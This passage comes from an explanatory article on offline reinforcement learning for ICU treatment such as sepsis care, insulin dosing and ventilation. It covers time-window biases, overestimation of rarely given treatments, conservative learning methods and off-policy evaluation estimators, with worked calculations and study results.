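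This fault is known as temporal misalignment. *Off by a Beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of sepsis policies, showed that it carries a serious risk of look-ahead bias, according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026). Look-ahead bias occurs when a model learns from information that would not be available at the time of the decision. A policy in use at 08:00 has no access to the average pressure for the next four hours, so it has to act on an earlier state, although it was trained on states in which the treatment had often begun to work.

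The recommended correction is to pair the state from each window with the treatment in the next. In the timeline, the state would come from 04:00 to 08:00 and the treatment from 08:00 to 12:00. Sun and Tang (2026) build their data this way in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

An older solution is more exact. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, ended a window at the moment of treatment and moved any later measurements into the following window. They described this step as rare in reinforcement learning but necessary. The three methods give very different accounts of the same morning:

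| Pairing of state and treatment | Pressure in the state | Pressure in the next state | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 08:00–12:00 | 64 | 71 | +7 |
| State from 04:00–08:00, treatment from 08:00–12:00 | 72 | 64 | −8 |
| State ends at 09:00, when treatment starts | 55 | 70 | +15 |

Only the last row preserves the order of events. In the first row, the state already includes part of the rise, so the drug looks weaker than it was. If the rebuilt AI Clinician paired its data this way, that would help explain why the bypass patient's simulated blood pressure barely responded to vasopressors. Ji and colleagues say only that the model may not represent the drug's effect accurately.

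In the middle row, the one-step correction removes the look-ahead but makes a drug that raises blood pressure appear to lower it. The fall to 55 happened after the earlier window had closed, so it counts as following the treatment.

Leaving past treatment out of the state can also distort the policy. Lu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with and without the total doses of fluid and vasopressor that each patient had already received. Without these totals, the average recommended dose was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluid, and the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point for every patient. Their explanation is that patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do worse and also to receive less from then on. If the state omits past doses, the patients who receive more now look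 healthier partly because they received less before, so further treatment appears more beneficial than it is. The three earlier sepsis studies that used this type of network had all left out past treatment.

### When averaging reverses cause and effect

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, described how averaging can reverse a treatment's apparent effect. The problem, which they called discretisation bias, is a form of confounding. Clinicians base decisions on particular readings at particular times. Averaging discards both, so a model trained on the averages may treat the condition that prompted a treatment as a result of it.

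Schulam and Saria used simulated data from a system that moves like a damped spring to show how averaging measurements over time windows can distort estimates of a treatment's effect. Each measurement had a one in five chance of appearing in the record, and treatment was more likely when recent recorded values were low. They averaged the measurements over windows of 1, 10, 20 or 25 time steps and fitted a model to estimate the effect of treatment. To make the task easy, they gave the model the correct value of every other parameter and the exact timing of every treatment. Even so, when treatment depended strongly on recent values, the models with windows of 20 and 25 steps estimated the opposite of its true effect. All the models were accurate when treatment did not depend on the measurements. A continuous-time model, which used no windows, was accurate throughout.

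Frost and colleagues measured how often real records have the order reversed. They studied 12,238 patients receiving continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and picked out every case where a clinician had clearly reacted to a glucose reading. Clinicians increased insulin after 39,342 readings above 10 mmol/L, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and decreased or stopped it after 2,049 readings below 3.9 mmol/L, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

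The team divided the records into windows of one to four hours and applied the one-step shift. When a glucose reading and the insulin change it prompted fall in the same window, the shifted data pair the insulin change with the previous window's glucose, so the reading appears to be a result of the change. This happened in more than 70% of the pairs, and the share rose with wider windows.

Simple arithmetic shows why shorter windows help so little. If a clinician reacts after L minutes and the windows are W minutes wide, the chance that both events fall in the same window is about

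1 − L/W

For a delay of 14 minutes, the share is 77% with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour windows. Windows would have to be 28 minutes wide to reduce it to half. Reversed pairs do not always mislead, because a patient with persistently high glucose may also have had high readings in the previous window. The damage is greatest after sudden changes, when good decisions matter most.

Averaging glucose readings hid many of the dangerous ones. For example, a reading of 3.0 mmol/L followed by one of 9.0 averages 6.0, which is normal. Averaging also merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

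### A trial on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues tested whether training on distorted records produces worse policies, which counting those records does not show. They used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of automated insulin delivery.

The team used 30 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Eighteen were for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A policy took as input the current glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrate, and it set the insulin infusion rate. Each episode lasted 48 hours unless glucose reached a life-threatening extreme. To imitate the irregular timing of real care, the team made each decision last a random period between 10 minutes and two hours.

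A policy trained by trial and error inside the simulator played the clinician. The team stopped its training at about 70 to 80% of its best performance, so that it was competent but left room for improvement, and recorded 10 million ten-minute steps of its care. They prepared these records in four ways:

- unprocessed, with every decision at its original time and for its original duration
- at 10-minute intervals, so that a dose held for an hour becomes six separate decisions
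- averaged over two-hour windows
- averaged over four-hour windows

Using the unprocessed records requires a small change to the Bellman equation, because decisions no longer last equally long. If the next decision comes Δt steps later, the learning target becomes

r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where r is the discounted sum of the rewards collected in between. With a γ of 0.99 per ten-minute step, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.99 if the next decision comes after ten minutes and by 0.94 if it comes after an hour. Researchers call this a semi-Markov decision process.

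The team trained three algorithms on each version, with 50 training runs per combination. Two were offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit and conservative Q-learning, and the third imitated the recorded doses. Both reinforcement learning methods did best on the unprocessed records and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician there. Performance fell with 10-minute intervals, and fell further with two-hour and then four-hour windows. All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician and scored up to 60% below those trained on unprocessed records. Among the policies trained on regular intervals, only implicit Q-learning with 10-minute intervals beat the clinician, and it did so modestly.

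The reward in this experiment combined a standard glucose risk score with a large penalty for ending an episode at an extreme glucose level, so a lower reward meant worse control. Only the policies trained on unprocessed records consistently improved both time in the healthy range and the rate of early endings. When the imitation policy was trained on two- or four-hour windows, nearly all its episodes ended early at an extreme glucose level. It was not trained to maximise reward, so its failure cannot have come from exploiting errors in estimated values.

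Frost and colleagues then estimated the value of each policy from stored records alone, using fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a separate Q-function to the policy under test. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the reinforcement learning policies trained on unprocessed and 10-minute records. For policies trained on two- and four-hour windows, the estimates were too high by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and predicted large improvements from policies that at best matched the simulated clinician. The evaluation used the same averaged records as the training, including the reversed sequences, so it overvalued the same mistakes. A hospital could therefore start a trial based on an estimate that is wrong for the same reason as the policy.

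These results may not fully apply to intensive care. Clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, whereas the simulated intervals were random and unrelated to the patient's condition. The policies also had far fewer variables than a sepsis policy has, which may have made them more sensitive to lost detail. The study did not include methods that learn a transition table, as the AI Clinician does.

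The team tested every policy with decisions at irregular times and again with decisions every 10 minutes, but never on the two- or four-hour schedule that some policies had learned. The loss of performance therefore combines the harm from distorted records with the harm from an unfamiliar schedule. Both matter for a policy meant to advise doctors whenever they need it, but a hospital that consulted its policy exactly every four hours might see a smaller loss.

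The study reviewed 50 healthcare papers published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-three divided their data into regular time intervals, most commonly four hours, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

### Does a shorter step help?

Lu and colleagues found earlier that the step size changes what a sepsis policy recommends. Compared with one-hour steps, four-hour steps made their policy give vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. When they used a similar design for the part of the network that summarises the patient's history, longer steps mainly increased fluid use instead, and the policy gave the maximum fluid dose more than twice as often. Changing only the random seed used in training also changed how often the policy gave vasopressors, with little effect on its estimated value. Some of the difference between step sizes may therefore be due to chance.

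They also explained why shorter time steps are not always better. With unlimited data, shorter steps would be better because the state would be closer to what the clinician saw and the policy could respond faster. But when data is limited, the extra decisions make the learned policy less stable.

Sun and Tang made the most careful comparison of step sizes on real sepsis records. They prepared the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III with steps of one, two, four and eight hours and chose the settings for each step size separately. Their algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 otherwise.

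A policy that acts every hour is hard to compare with one that acts every eight hours, because each would normally be tested on records divided into steps of its own length. Sun and Tang translated doses between step sizes so that they could test every policy on all four versions of the records. They tested a four-hour policy on one-hour records by repeating its recommendation for four consecutive hours, and a one-hour policy on four-hour records by assuming that its first recommendation continued for the whole window.

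The table gives the estimated values of the policies that used a fixed model of clinicians' habits. Sun and Tang selected a separate policy for each cell. The clinicians' own policy had a value of 94.09.

| Policy's time step | Tested on 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 93.48 | 94.87 | 94.12 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 95.16 | 94.87 | 94.13 |
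| 4 hours | 97.58 (few usable patients) | 91.35 (few usable patients) | 94.92 | 92.66 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 91.80 | 94.37 | 94.06 |

Sun and Tang concluded that policies with one- and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. Only the two-hour policies are above the clinicians in every column, and the margins are small. The 95% confidence interval includes the clinicians' value in 15 of the 16 cells and excludes it by 0.03 points in the other. On four-hour records, the step size made almost no difference.

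The pattern also changed when a neural network learned the clinicians' habits during training. The resulting policies were less stable. On eight-hour records, the best one used four-hour steps and had an estimated value of 97.08.

Both studies give reasons to doubt the four-hour convention, but they also suggest that making the steps as short as possible can make the policy worse. Sun and Tang's two-hour policies did slightly better than their one-hour policies. In the insulin simulator, 10-minute intervals were worse than the original decision times, even when the policy could act every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that dividing one decision into many gives a policy more chances to err and drift into unfamiliar states.

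The two studies disagree about how much the step size matters. The insulin experiment found large losses that grew steadily with step size, while the sepsis comparison found small differences in no consistent order. The amount of data may be one reason. The simulator supplied the equivalent of more than ten years of records for each of 18 virtual patients, enough to learn from fine detail. The sepsis patients averaged about two days each and varied far more. Insulin may also be a harsher test, since clinicians typically adjusted it within 15 minutes of an abnormal reading.

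How the two groups measured performance probably matters more. Frost and colleagues tested their policies on simulated patients. Sun and Tang had only retrospective estimates, and all their records, including the one-hour version, consisted of windows with the one-step shift. In the insulin experiment, estimates from similarly prepared records hid most of the harm. The small differences in the sepsis study are therefore weak evidence that the choice of time step is harmless, and they cannot show that a two-hour step is safe.

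## When the policy recommends treatments that clinicians rarely gave

Careful preparation of the records cannot supply data on treatments that clinicians never tried. For most kinds of patient, most possible treatments are rare or missing in the data, but the algorithm still recommends whichever has the highest estimated value (Q-value). This favours treatments whose values are overestimated by chance, which happens most often when few patients received them.

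### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose that usual care in some state has a true survival rate of 92%, and that each of ten rarer treatments has a true rate of 80%. Clinicians gave each rare treatment to six patients. The chance that all six survive on a given treatment is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the chance that at least one of the ten treatments shows 100% survival is about 95%. Picking the treatment with the highest estimate introduces bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. If clinicians had given each treatment to 160 patients, an inferior one would almost never have shown a higher survival rate than usual care.

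A table of counts can leave out treatments that nobody received, but a neural network produces a Q-value for every treatment, extrapolating from the others when a treatment was never tried. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting inaccuracy extrapolation error.

The Bellman update then spreads the error, because it uses the highest Q-value in the next state. If one overrated treatment raises that value from 20 to 60, any treatment that leads to the state half the time gains 0.99 × 0.5 × 40, or about 20 points, and earlier states gain in turn. Rearranged, the equation that Fujimoto and co-workers derived for a table of Q-values is

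error(s, a) = Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] × [r + γV̂(s′)] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × error(s′)

where P̂ and V̂ are estimates from the data. The part with P̂ − P is new error from mistaken transition probabilities, and the part with error(s′) comes from later states. With a γ of 0.99, an error loses only 13% of its size over 14 steps.

A program that could act would soon try the overrated treatment, get a poor result and lower its estimate. A program that learns only from a fixed set of records can't test the treatment, so the error goes uncorrected. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this by training two copies of the same algorithm on identical data from a simulated one-legged robot, while letting only one copy choose the robot's movements. The other copy performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable.

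### Six survivors out of six

The AI Clinician recommended a rarely given dose for the bypass patient whose simulated treatment Ji and colleagues inspected. Her state occurred 632 times in the training data, and clinicians gave that dose in six of those cases. The AI Clinician's code discards only treatments that occurred fewer than five times in a state, so it kept this one.

| Treatment in this state | Survived | Died | Observed survival | Exact 95% lower bound |
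|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended: 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor | 6 | 0 | 100% | 54% |
| Usual care: 30 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | 148 | 13 | 92% | 87% |

The lower bound for the recommended dose is the survival rate p at which all six patients would survive only 2.5% of the time, so p⁶ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.54. A rule that compared lower bounds would choose usual care by a wide margin. Even if the two treatments were equally good, there would be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

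The team then looked at the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest. On average, clinicians had chosen it 1.5% of the time (about six times per state), compared with 35.7% (about 155 times) for the most common treatment. These states account for 26% of the steps in the training data. In 99 of them, the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87, and a large dose in 49.

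Those numbers are close to what random choice would produce. Of the 25 possible actions, 20 include a vasopressor and ten include a large dose, so picking at random would give a vasopressor in about 80 states and a large dose in about 40. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, found an even closer match to random choice when they trained a similar system on survival alone. In 722 of its 750 states, clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 78% of those states and a large dose in 41%. One would expect this match if the estimates contained little real information about which dose is best, though it does not prove that the recommendations came from noise.

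### Restricting the choice to recorded treatments

The most direct remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, excludes rare treatments when it takes the maximum. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for discrete actions, which suits doses sorted into levels. It first estimates G(a | s), the probability that clinicians give treatment a in state s, and then uses the learning target

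r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over treatments with G(a′ | s′) > τ × (the largest G in s′)

With τ at 0.3, a treatment must be more than 30% as common as the most common one. The six-patient dose was about 4% as common as usual care, so the rule would exclude it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies a similar idea. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions proposes doses, and a separate value estimate is used to choose among them.

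Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a tabular version does at least as well as the behaviour policy, but only if a given treatment always has the same effect in a given state, which is not true of patients. A strict threshold can also do harm. When Satija and colleagues removed every combination of state and treatment that occurred fewer than 100 times, the estimated survival return of an ordinary policy was 11, compared with 66 for clinicians.

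### Lowering the values of rare treatments

Conservative Q-learning leaves every treatment available but adds a penalty to the training objective. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave its most widely used form:

loss = α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ × average of [Q(s, a_rec) − target]²

Here a_rec is the treatment in the record, and the sum runs over all treatments. The squared term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. The log-sum-exp term is close to the largest Q-value in the state, so minimising it lowers the Q-value of whichever treatment looks best. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) raises the Q-value of the recorded treatment, which happens often for common treatments and seldom for rare ones.

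The setting α decides how much evidence a rare treatment needs. Take the six-patient dose and usual care as the only two options, with 6 and 161 records. Minimising the loss for this one state gives

Q(a) = estimate(a) − α × [m(a)/p(a) − 1]

where p(a) is the treatment's share of the records and m(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of exp Q over both treatments. When the two Q-values are equal, m is one half for each, so the rare dose loses 12.9α and usual care gains 0.5α. If survival scores +1 and death −1, the estimates are 1 and 0.84, and usual care wins once α exceeds about 0.012. If the rewards are ±100, α must exceed 1.2. An α copied from another study is therefore meaningless without its reward scale.

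Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state very likely does not exceed its true value. The result applies to the policy's average over treatments, so individual Q-values can still be too high. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a "guarded" version because the standard version may still overvalue treatments with weak support.

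### Learning only from recorded treatments

Implicit Q-learning never asks for the value of an untried treatment. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with a separate value V(s), which they fitted to the Q-values of recorded treatments. With u = Q(s, a_rec) − V(s), the two objectives to minimise are

for V: average of w × u², where w = τ if u is positive and 1 − τ if it is negative

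for Q: average of [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a_rec)]²

V is the average value of past treatment at τ = 0.5 and approaches the value of the best treatment in the records as τ approaches 1. The final policy imitates recorded treatments, weighting each by exp(β × u), so a larger β more strongly favours those valued above V.

This removes extrapolation to untried treatments, but a lucky result for a rare treatment can still raise V. On a scale of ±100, the dose given to six patients has an estimate of 100 and usual care has 84. Fitting V to these 167 records gives 84.4 at τ = 0.5, 87.9 at τ = 0.9 and 96.6 at τ = 0.99, where the six records have more total weight than the other 161.

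### Copying clinicians where the records are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, started from the existing policy, or baseline, and changed it only where there was enough data. If a treatment occurs fewer than N times in a state, the new policy gives it with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the treatment with the highest Q-value among those that occur at least N times. The learning target is

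r + γ Σ_rare π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ [Σ_common π_b(a′ | s′)] × max_common Q(s′, a′)

where π_b is the baseline policy. With N at 100, the new policy would give the six-patient dose about 1% of the time, as clinicians did. Nobody knows the clinicians' exact policy, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that safety bounds still hold with an estimate of it.

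The attraction is a guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline. The guarantee is very loose at the size of a hospital database. Laroche and colleagues built on an earlier result in which every combination of state and treatment must occur at least

N = 8V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × log(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / δ)

times, where V is the largest possible return, ζ the tolerated loss, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance of failure. For the AI Clinician's 750 states, 25 actions and γ of 0.99, tolerating a loss of 10 points with 95% confidence requires more than four billion occurrences of each combination. In practice, researchers choose N by trial, and the evidence for safety comes from simulations.

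### Tests on hospital data

Satija and colleagues applied a softer version of this method to 20,954 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They used a reward of ±100 depending on survival and a penalty of 10 whenever the policy chose a treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in that state. Their constraint kept the policy close to clinicians' choices where data was scarce and required it to do at least as well as clinicians on both the reward and the penalty. They estimated the results with a doubly robust method, which combines a model of outcomes with importance sampling.

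| Policy | Estimated survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Trained on survival, no constraint | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Trained on survival, with constraint | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Trained on both rewards, no constraint | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Trained on both rewards, with constraint | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The constraint removed nearly all of the apparent gain when the policy was trained on survival alone, but made almost no difference when the reward also included the penalty. The improvement therefore came from adding the penalty to the reward. The constrained policy trained with the penalty recommended vasopressors in 13% of the 722 states where clinicians usually gave none.

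The survival estimates are hard to believe. Discounting reduces a survivor's return over a stay of average length to about 88. A return of 97.7 would require almost every patient to survive and leave within about three steps, and even 87 would require almost no deaths over stays of average length. Satija and colleagues warned against reading the results as evidence that the policies were ready for intensive care.

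In an early test of conservative Q-learning for sepsis, *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022) added the conservative penalty to an existing deep Q-network. They compared its doses with clinicians' but did not estimate patient outcomes. For the sickest patients, with SOFA scores above 15, the new policy chose high vasopressor doses, as clinicians did, while the original network did not. As with the AI Clinician, mortality was lowest where recommended and actual doses matched, which is weak evidence of benefit. The study shows that the penalty makes the policy resemble clinicians more closely, as intended. The team called for off-policy evaluation next.

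DeepVent, a ventilation policy from the same period, did have such an evaluation. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) used conservative Q-learning to train it to choose the volume of each breath, the oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 possible actions. The terminal reward was +1 for survival to 90 days and −1 for death, and the best-performing version added an intermediate reward based on a severity score.

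Fitted Q-evaluation estimated DeepVent's value at 0.743, compared with 0.572 for a model that imitated clinicians. The clinicians' own average return was 0.502. An ordinary double deep Q-network had average estimated values above 1, although the return can't exceed the reward of 1 for survival. The overestimate was larger for unusual patients, those with at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1%. The ordinary network also often recommended breaths above 15 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, a range associated with lung injury. Most of DeepVent's recommendations were between 5 and 7.5 mL per kilogram, within the usual range of 4 to 8.

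This is good evidence that the penalty prevents extreme settings, but weaker evidence of better survival. DeepVent's discount factor was 0.75. With four-hour steps over 72 hours, the survival reward counts for less than 1% of its full value at the first decision, so the early settings depended mostly on the short-term score. The evaluation probably used a weaker discount, since the reported values would otherwise be far too high for stays of that length. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper, tries to go beyond retrospective estimates by checking a conservative policy on simulated patients.

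DeepVent and the sepsis network of Kaushik and colleagues both set α to 0.1, but the sepsis network's terminal reward was ±15. With rewards of ±15, the policy in the two-treatment calculation above would choose usual care only if α exceeded about 0.18. With α at 0.1, it would therefore choose usual care on DeepVent's reward scale but the six-patient dose on the sepsis network's.

A more recent method penalises distance from the data instead of low probability. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measured how far each recorded pair of patient state and treatment lies from its ten nearest neighbours, and trained implicit Q-learning on the reward

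r − λ × max(0, U)

where U is that distance after standardisation and λ grows with it. The closest 30% of records have no penalty. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, the resulting policy matched clinicians' choices 64.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for standard implicit Q-learning. In the last few steps of each stay, it matched them more often, 86.4% of the time compared with 75.0%.

Wanjari interprets this as safe improvement, because the policy's choices also had slightly higher Q-values than the clinicians' (by 0.014, compared with −0.017 for the standard method). Those Q-values came from the model under test, so they cannot show whether it overestimates the value of its own choices. Agreement with clinicians at the end of a stay is no better a measure of benefit, since it includes agreement with the treatment of patients who died. The distance also rises when the patient, rather than the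 treatment, is unusual, so even standard care for a patient with a rare illness incurs a penalty.

### What a benchmark can show about rare treatments

Alif and colleagues compared these methods on ICU-Sepsis, where survival scores 1 and death 0. The benchmark assigns treatments with 20 or fewer records in a state the average effect of the common ones. The alternative is to assume that rare treatments always kill the patient. The true survival rate in this model is at least the rate under the second assumption and, if rare treatments are no better than common ones, at most the rate under the first.

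| Policy | Stays with at least one rare treatment | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | Survival if they are average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.6% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 1.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Batch-constrained, with rare treatments forbidden | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

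All three methods greatly reduced the use of rare treatments, but none eliminated it without an explicit ban. Random treatment looks as good as clinicians' care under the benchmark's default assumption. Only 6.6% of comparisons involving a policy that uses rare treatments have the same winner regardless of those treatments' true effects.

The benchmark cannot measure how much a policy loses by avoiding rare treatments. Under either assumption, the best policy that avoids them is also the best policy overall, so forbidding them never lowers the highest achievable score. In real care, however, a rare treatment may be the right one. Clinicians used at least one rare treatment in nearly half of the simulated stays.

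### Where caution stops helping

All these methods assume that estimates are more reliable for treatments clinicians used often, which keeps the policy close to past practice. If doctors at a hospital usually start vasopressors too late, early starts are rare in its records, and a cautious policy will avoid them. If nearly all patients received the same treatment, the policy can only repeat it. The largest gains are possible where clinicians often treated similar patients differently, because the data then contains enough examples of each option to compare them.

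The penalty can also be far larger than the uncertainty warrants. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, without approximation error, conservative Q-learning underestimates a policy's value in proportion to

Σ (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s))² / π_b(a | s)

For a policy that always gives one treatment, this is 1/p − 1, where p is the treatment's share of past care. It is 104 for the six-patient dose and 2.9 for usual care. The penalty depends on the treatment's share, not the number of patients who received it. If the database were 100 times larger, 600 patients would have received the dose and researchers would know its value much better, but the penalty would be the same unless they lowered α.

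More data and more caution do not remove confounding. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) resampled its data to put confidence bounds on each Q-value and labelled treatments as accepted, rejected or unobserved. These labels are more useful to a doctor than a single recommendation, but the system rejected 69.9% of clinicians' actual decisions with 99% confidence. Liu and colleagues found that it was biased against aggressive treatment because the patients who received the most treatment were also the most likely to die. The bounds measured only the uncertainty due to chance. When Alif and colleagues hid from the model whether patients had diabetes in a simulated version of sepsis, 43.7% of the policy rankings that their method certified as reliable were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the model had the full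 patient state.

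## Estimating a policy's value without trying it on patients

Researchers nearly always justify a clinical policy with off-policy evaluation, which they do in two basic ways. They can fit a model that predicts outcomes and apply it to the policy's choices, or find past patients whose treatment resembled those choices and average their outcomes. Either approach assumes the records include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

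Studies use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Luo and colleagues note that the AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, while several other sepsis studies used variants of a doubly robust estimator.

### Predicting outcomes with a model

The quickest method reuses the Q-values from training. This direct estimate is

V_direct = average over patients of Σ π(a | s₀) × Q̂(s₀, a)

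where s₀ is a patient's first state and the sum runs over all treatments. It is correct only if Q̂ is accurate for the treatments that the policy chooses, which tend to be the ones that Q̂ overrates. The dose that all six patients survived would score 100% in the evaluation for the same reason that the policy recommended it.

Luo and colleagues define the direct method with the Q-function of the clinicians' policy instead. That version estimates what would happen if the new policy made one decision and clinicians made all the later ones, so it can miss harm that builds up over several doses.

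Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) discards the Q-values from training and fits a new Q-function to the policy under test. It repeatedly adjusts Q̂(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q̂(s′, a′)

and then averages over the first states, as in the direct estimate. This target has no maximum, unlike the one in Q-learning, so it does not pick out the most overrated treatment at every step. FQE fails when the records contain few examples of what the policy would do, because the network then has to extrapolate. If researchers fit it to the same patients who trained the policy, the six lucky survivors also count in the policy's favour twice. Badly prepared records cause further errors, such as the inflated estimates that Frost and colleagues found with wide time windows.

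### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling needs no model of outcomes. It gives each past patient the weight

w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where a is the recorded treatment and π_b is the clinicians' probability of giving it. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) then estimates the policy's value from the patients' actual returns G:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If a patient's treatment was twice as likely under the policy as under the clinicians at each of three steps, that patient has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The method works only if clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy would give, and if researchers have estimated π_b accurately. Errors in small probabilities matter most because π_b is in the denominator. If clinicians gave a treatment 2% of the time but researchers estimate 1%, the patient's weight doubles.

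Most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state and give every other treatment a probability of zero. A single disagreement therefore reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose clinicians agree with the policy at 80% of steps, independently each time. The chance that a 20-step course matches throughout is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

Only about 12 patients in 1,000 contribute to the estimate. Even patients whose doctors followed the policy at 19 of 20 steps are excluded. If doctors had a 90% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, about 122 patients in 1,000 would count. If the chance were 50%, researchers would need about a million patients to expect one whose treatment matched the policy at all 20 steps.

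Even the number of matching patients can exaggerate how much information is left, since their weights may be very unequal. The effective sample size corrects for this:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. If all 12 matching patients have the same weight, the ESS is 12. Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 patients had five-step stays and 500 had 20-step stays, again with 80% agreement. About 164 short stays and six long ones match. Each short stay has a weight of 1/0.8⁵, or 3.1, and each long stay has a weight of 1/0.8²⁰, or 87. The ESS is

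(164 × 3.05 + 6 × 86.7)² / (164 × 3.05² + 6 × 86.7²) ≈ 22

The 170 matching patients provide only as much information as 22 patients would, and the six long-stay patients account for half the total weight. One more death among those six would lower the estimated survival rate by 8.5 percentage points.

Researchers commonly avoid zero weights by softening the policy, as *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes. The softened policy might give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and divide the remaining 1% among the other 24. This recovers little information, because if a patient received a different treatment that clinicians had a 20% probability of choosing, the patient's weight is still multiplied by about 0.002. Researchers also cap the ratio at each step, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it.

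The effective sample size (ESS) can be too small even when the dataset is large and each patient has few decisions. In Rhee's stroke study, each patient had only two decisions, but the ESS was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. That is 0.2%, compared with a common rule of thumb of 10%.

### Combining the two approaches

A doubly robust (DR) estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weighted patients to correct it. One widely used form is

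V_DR = average of V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ uᵢₜ × [r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

where V̂(s) is the average Q̂ of the treatments the policy would give in s, and uᵢₜ is patient i's share of the total weight at step t. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse the recorded step turned out than the model predicted. Researchers usually take Q̂ from FQE.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, its estimate is guaranteed to be right if either the outcome model or the model of clinicians' habits is right. The guarantee fails if both are wrong. In small samples, the correction has the same weakness as importance sampling, because one heavily weighted patient can change the estimate a lot. Suppose survival scores +1 and death −1, and the model predicts 0.8 for a patient who has 60% of the weight at the last step. If that patient dies, the policy's estimated value falls by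 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 before discounting, more than half the entire scale.

### Which estimator to believe

Researchers can use a simulator to find out which estimator ranks policies best, because they can run each policy and observe its true value. Tang and Wiens did this in 2021 with 96 policies in a sepsis simulator. They measured the rank correlation between each estimator's ranking and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

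| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Weighted DR, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The policy's own Q-values | below 0.3 |

FQE ranked the policies most accurately but needed the most computation, because it fits a separate Q-function for each candidate. Tang and Wiens therefore suggested first discarding weak candidates with a method that needs less computation.

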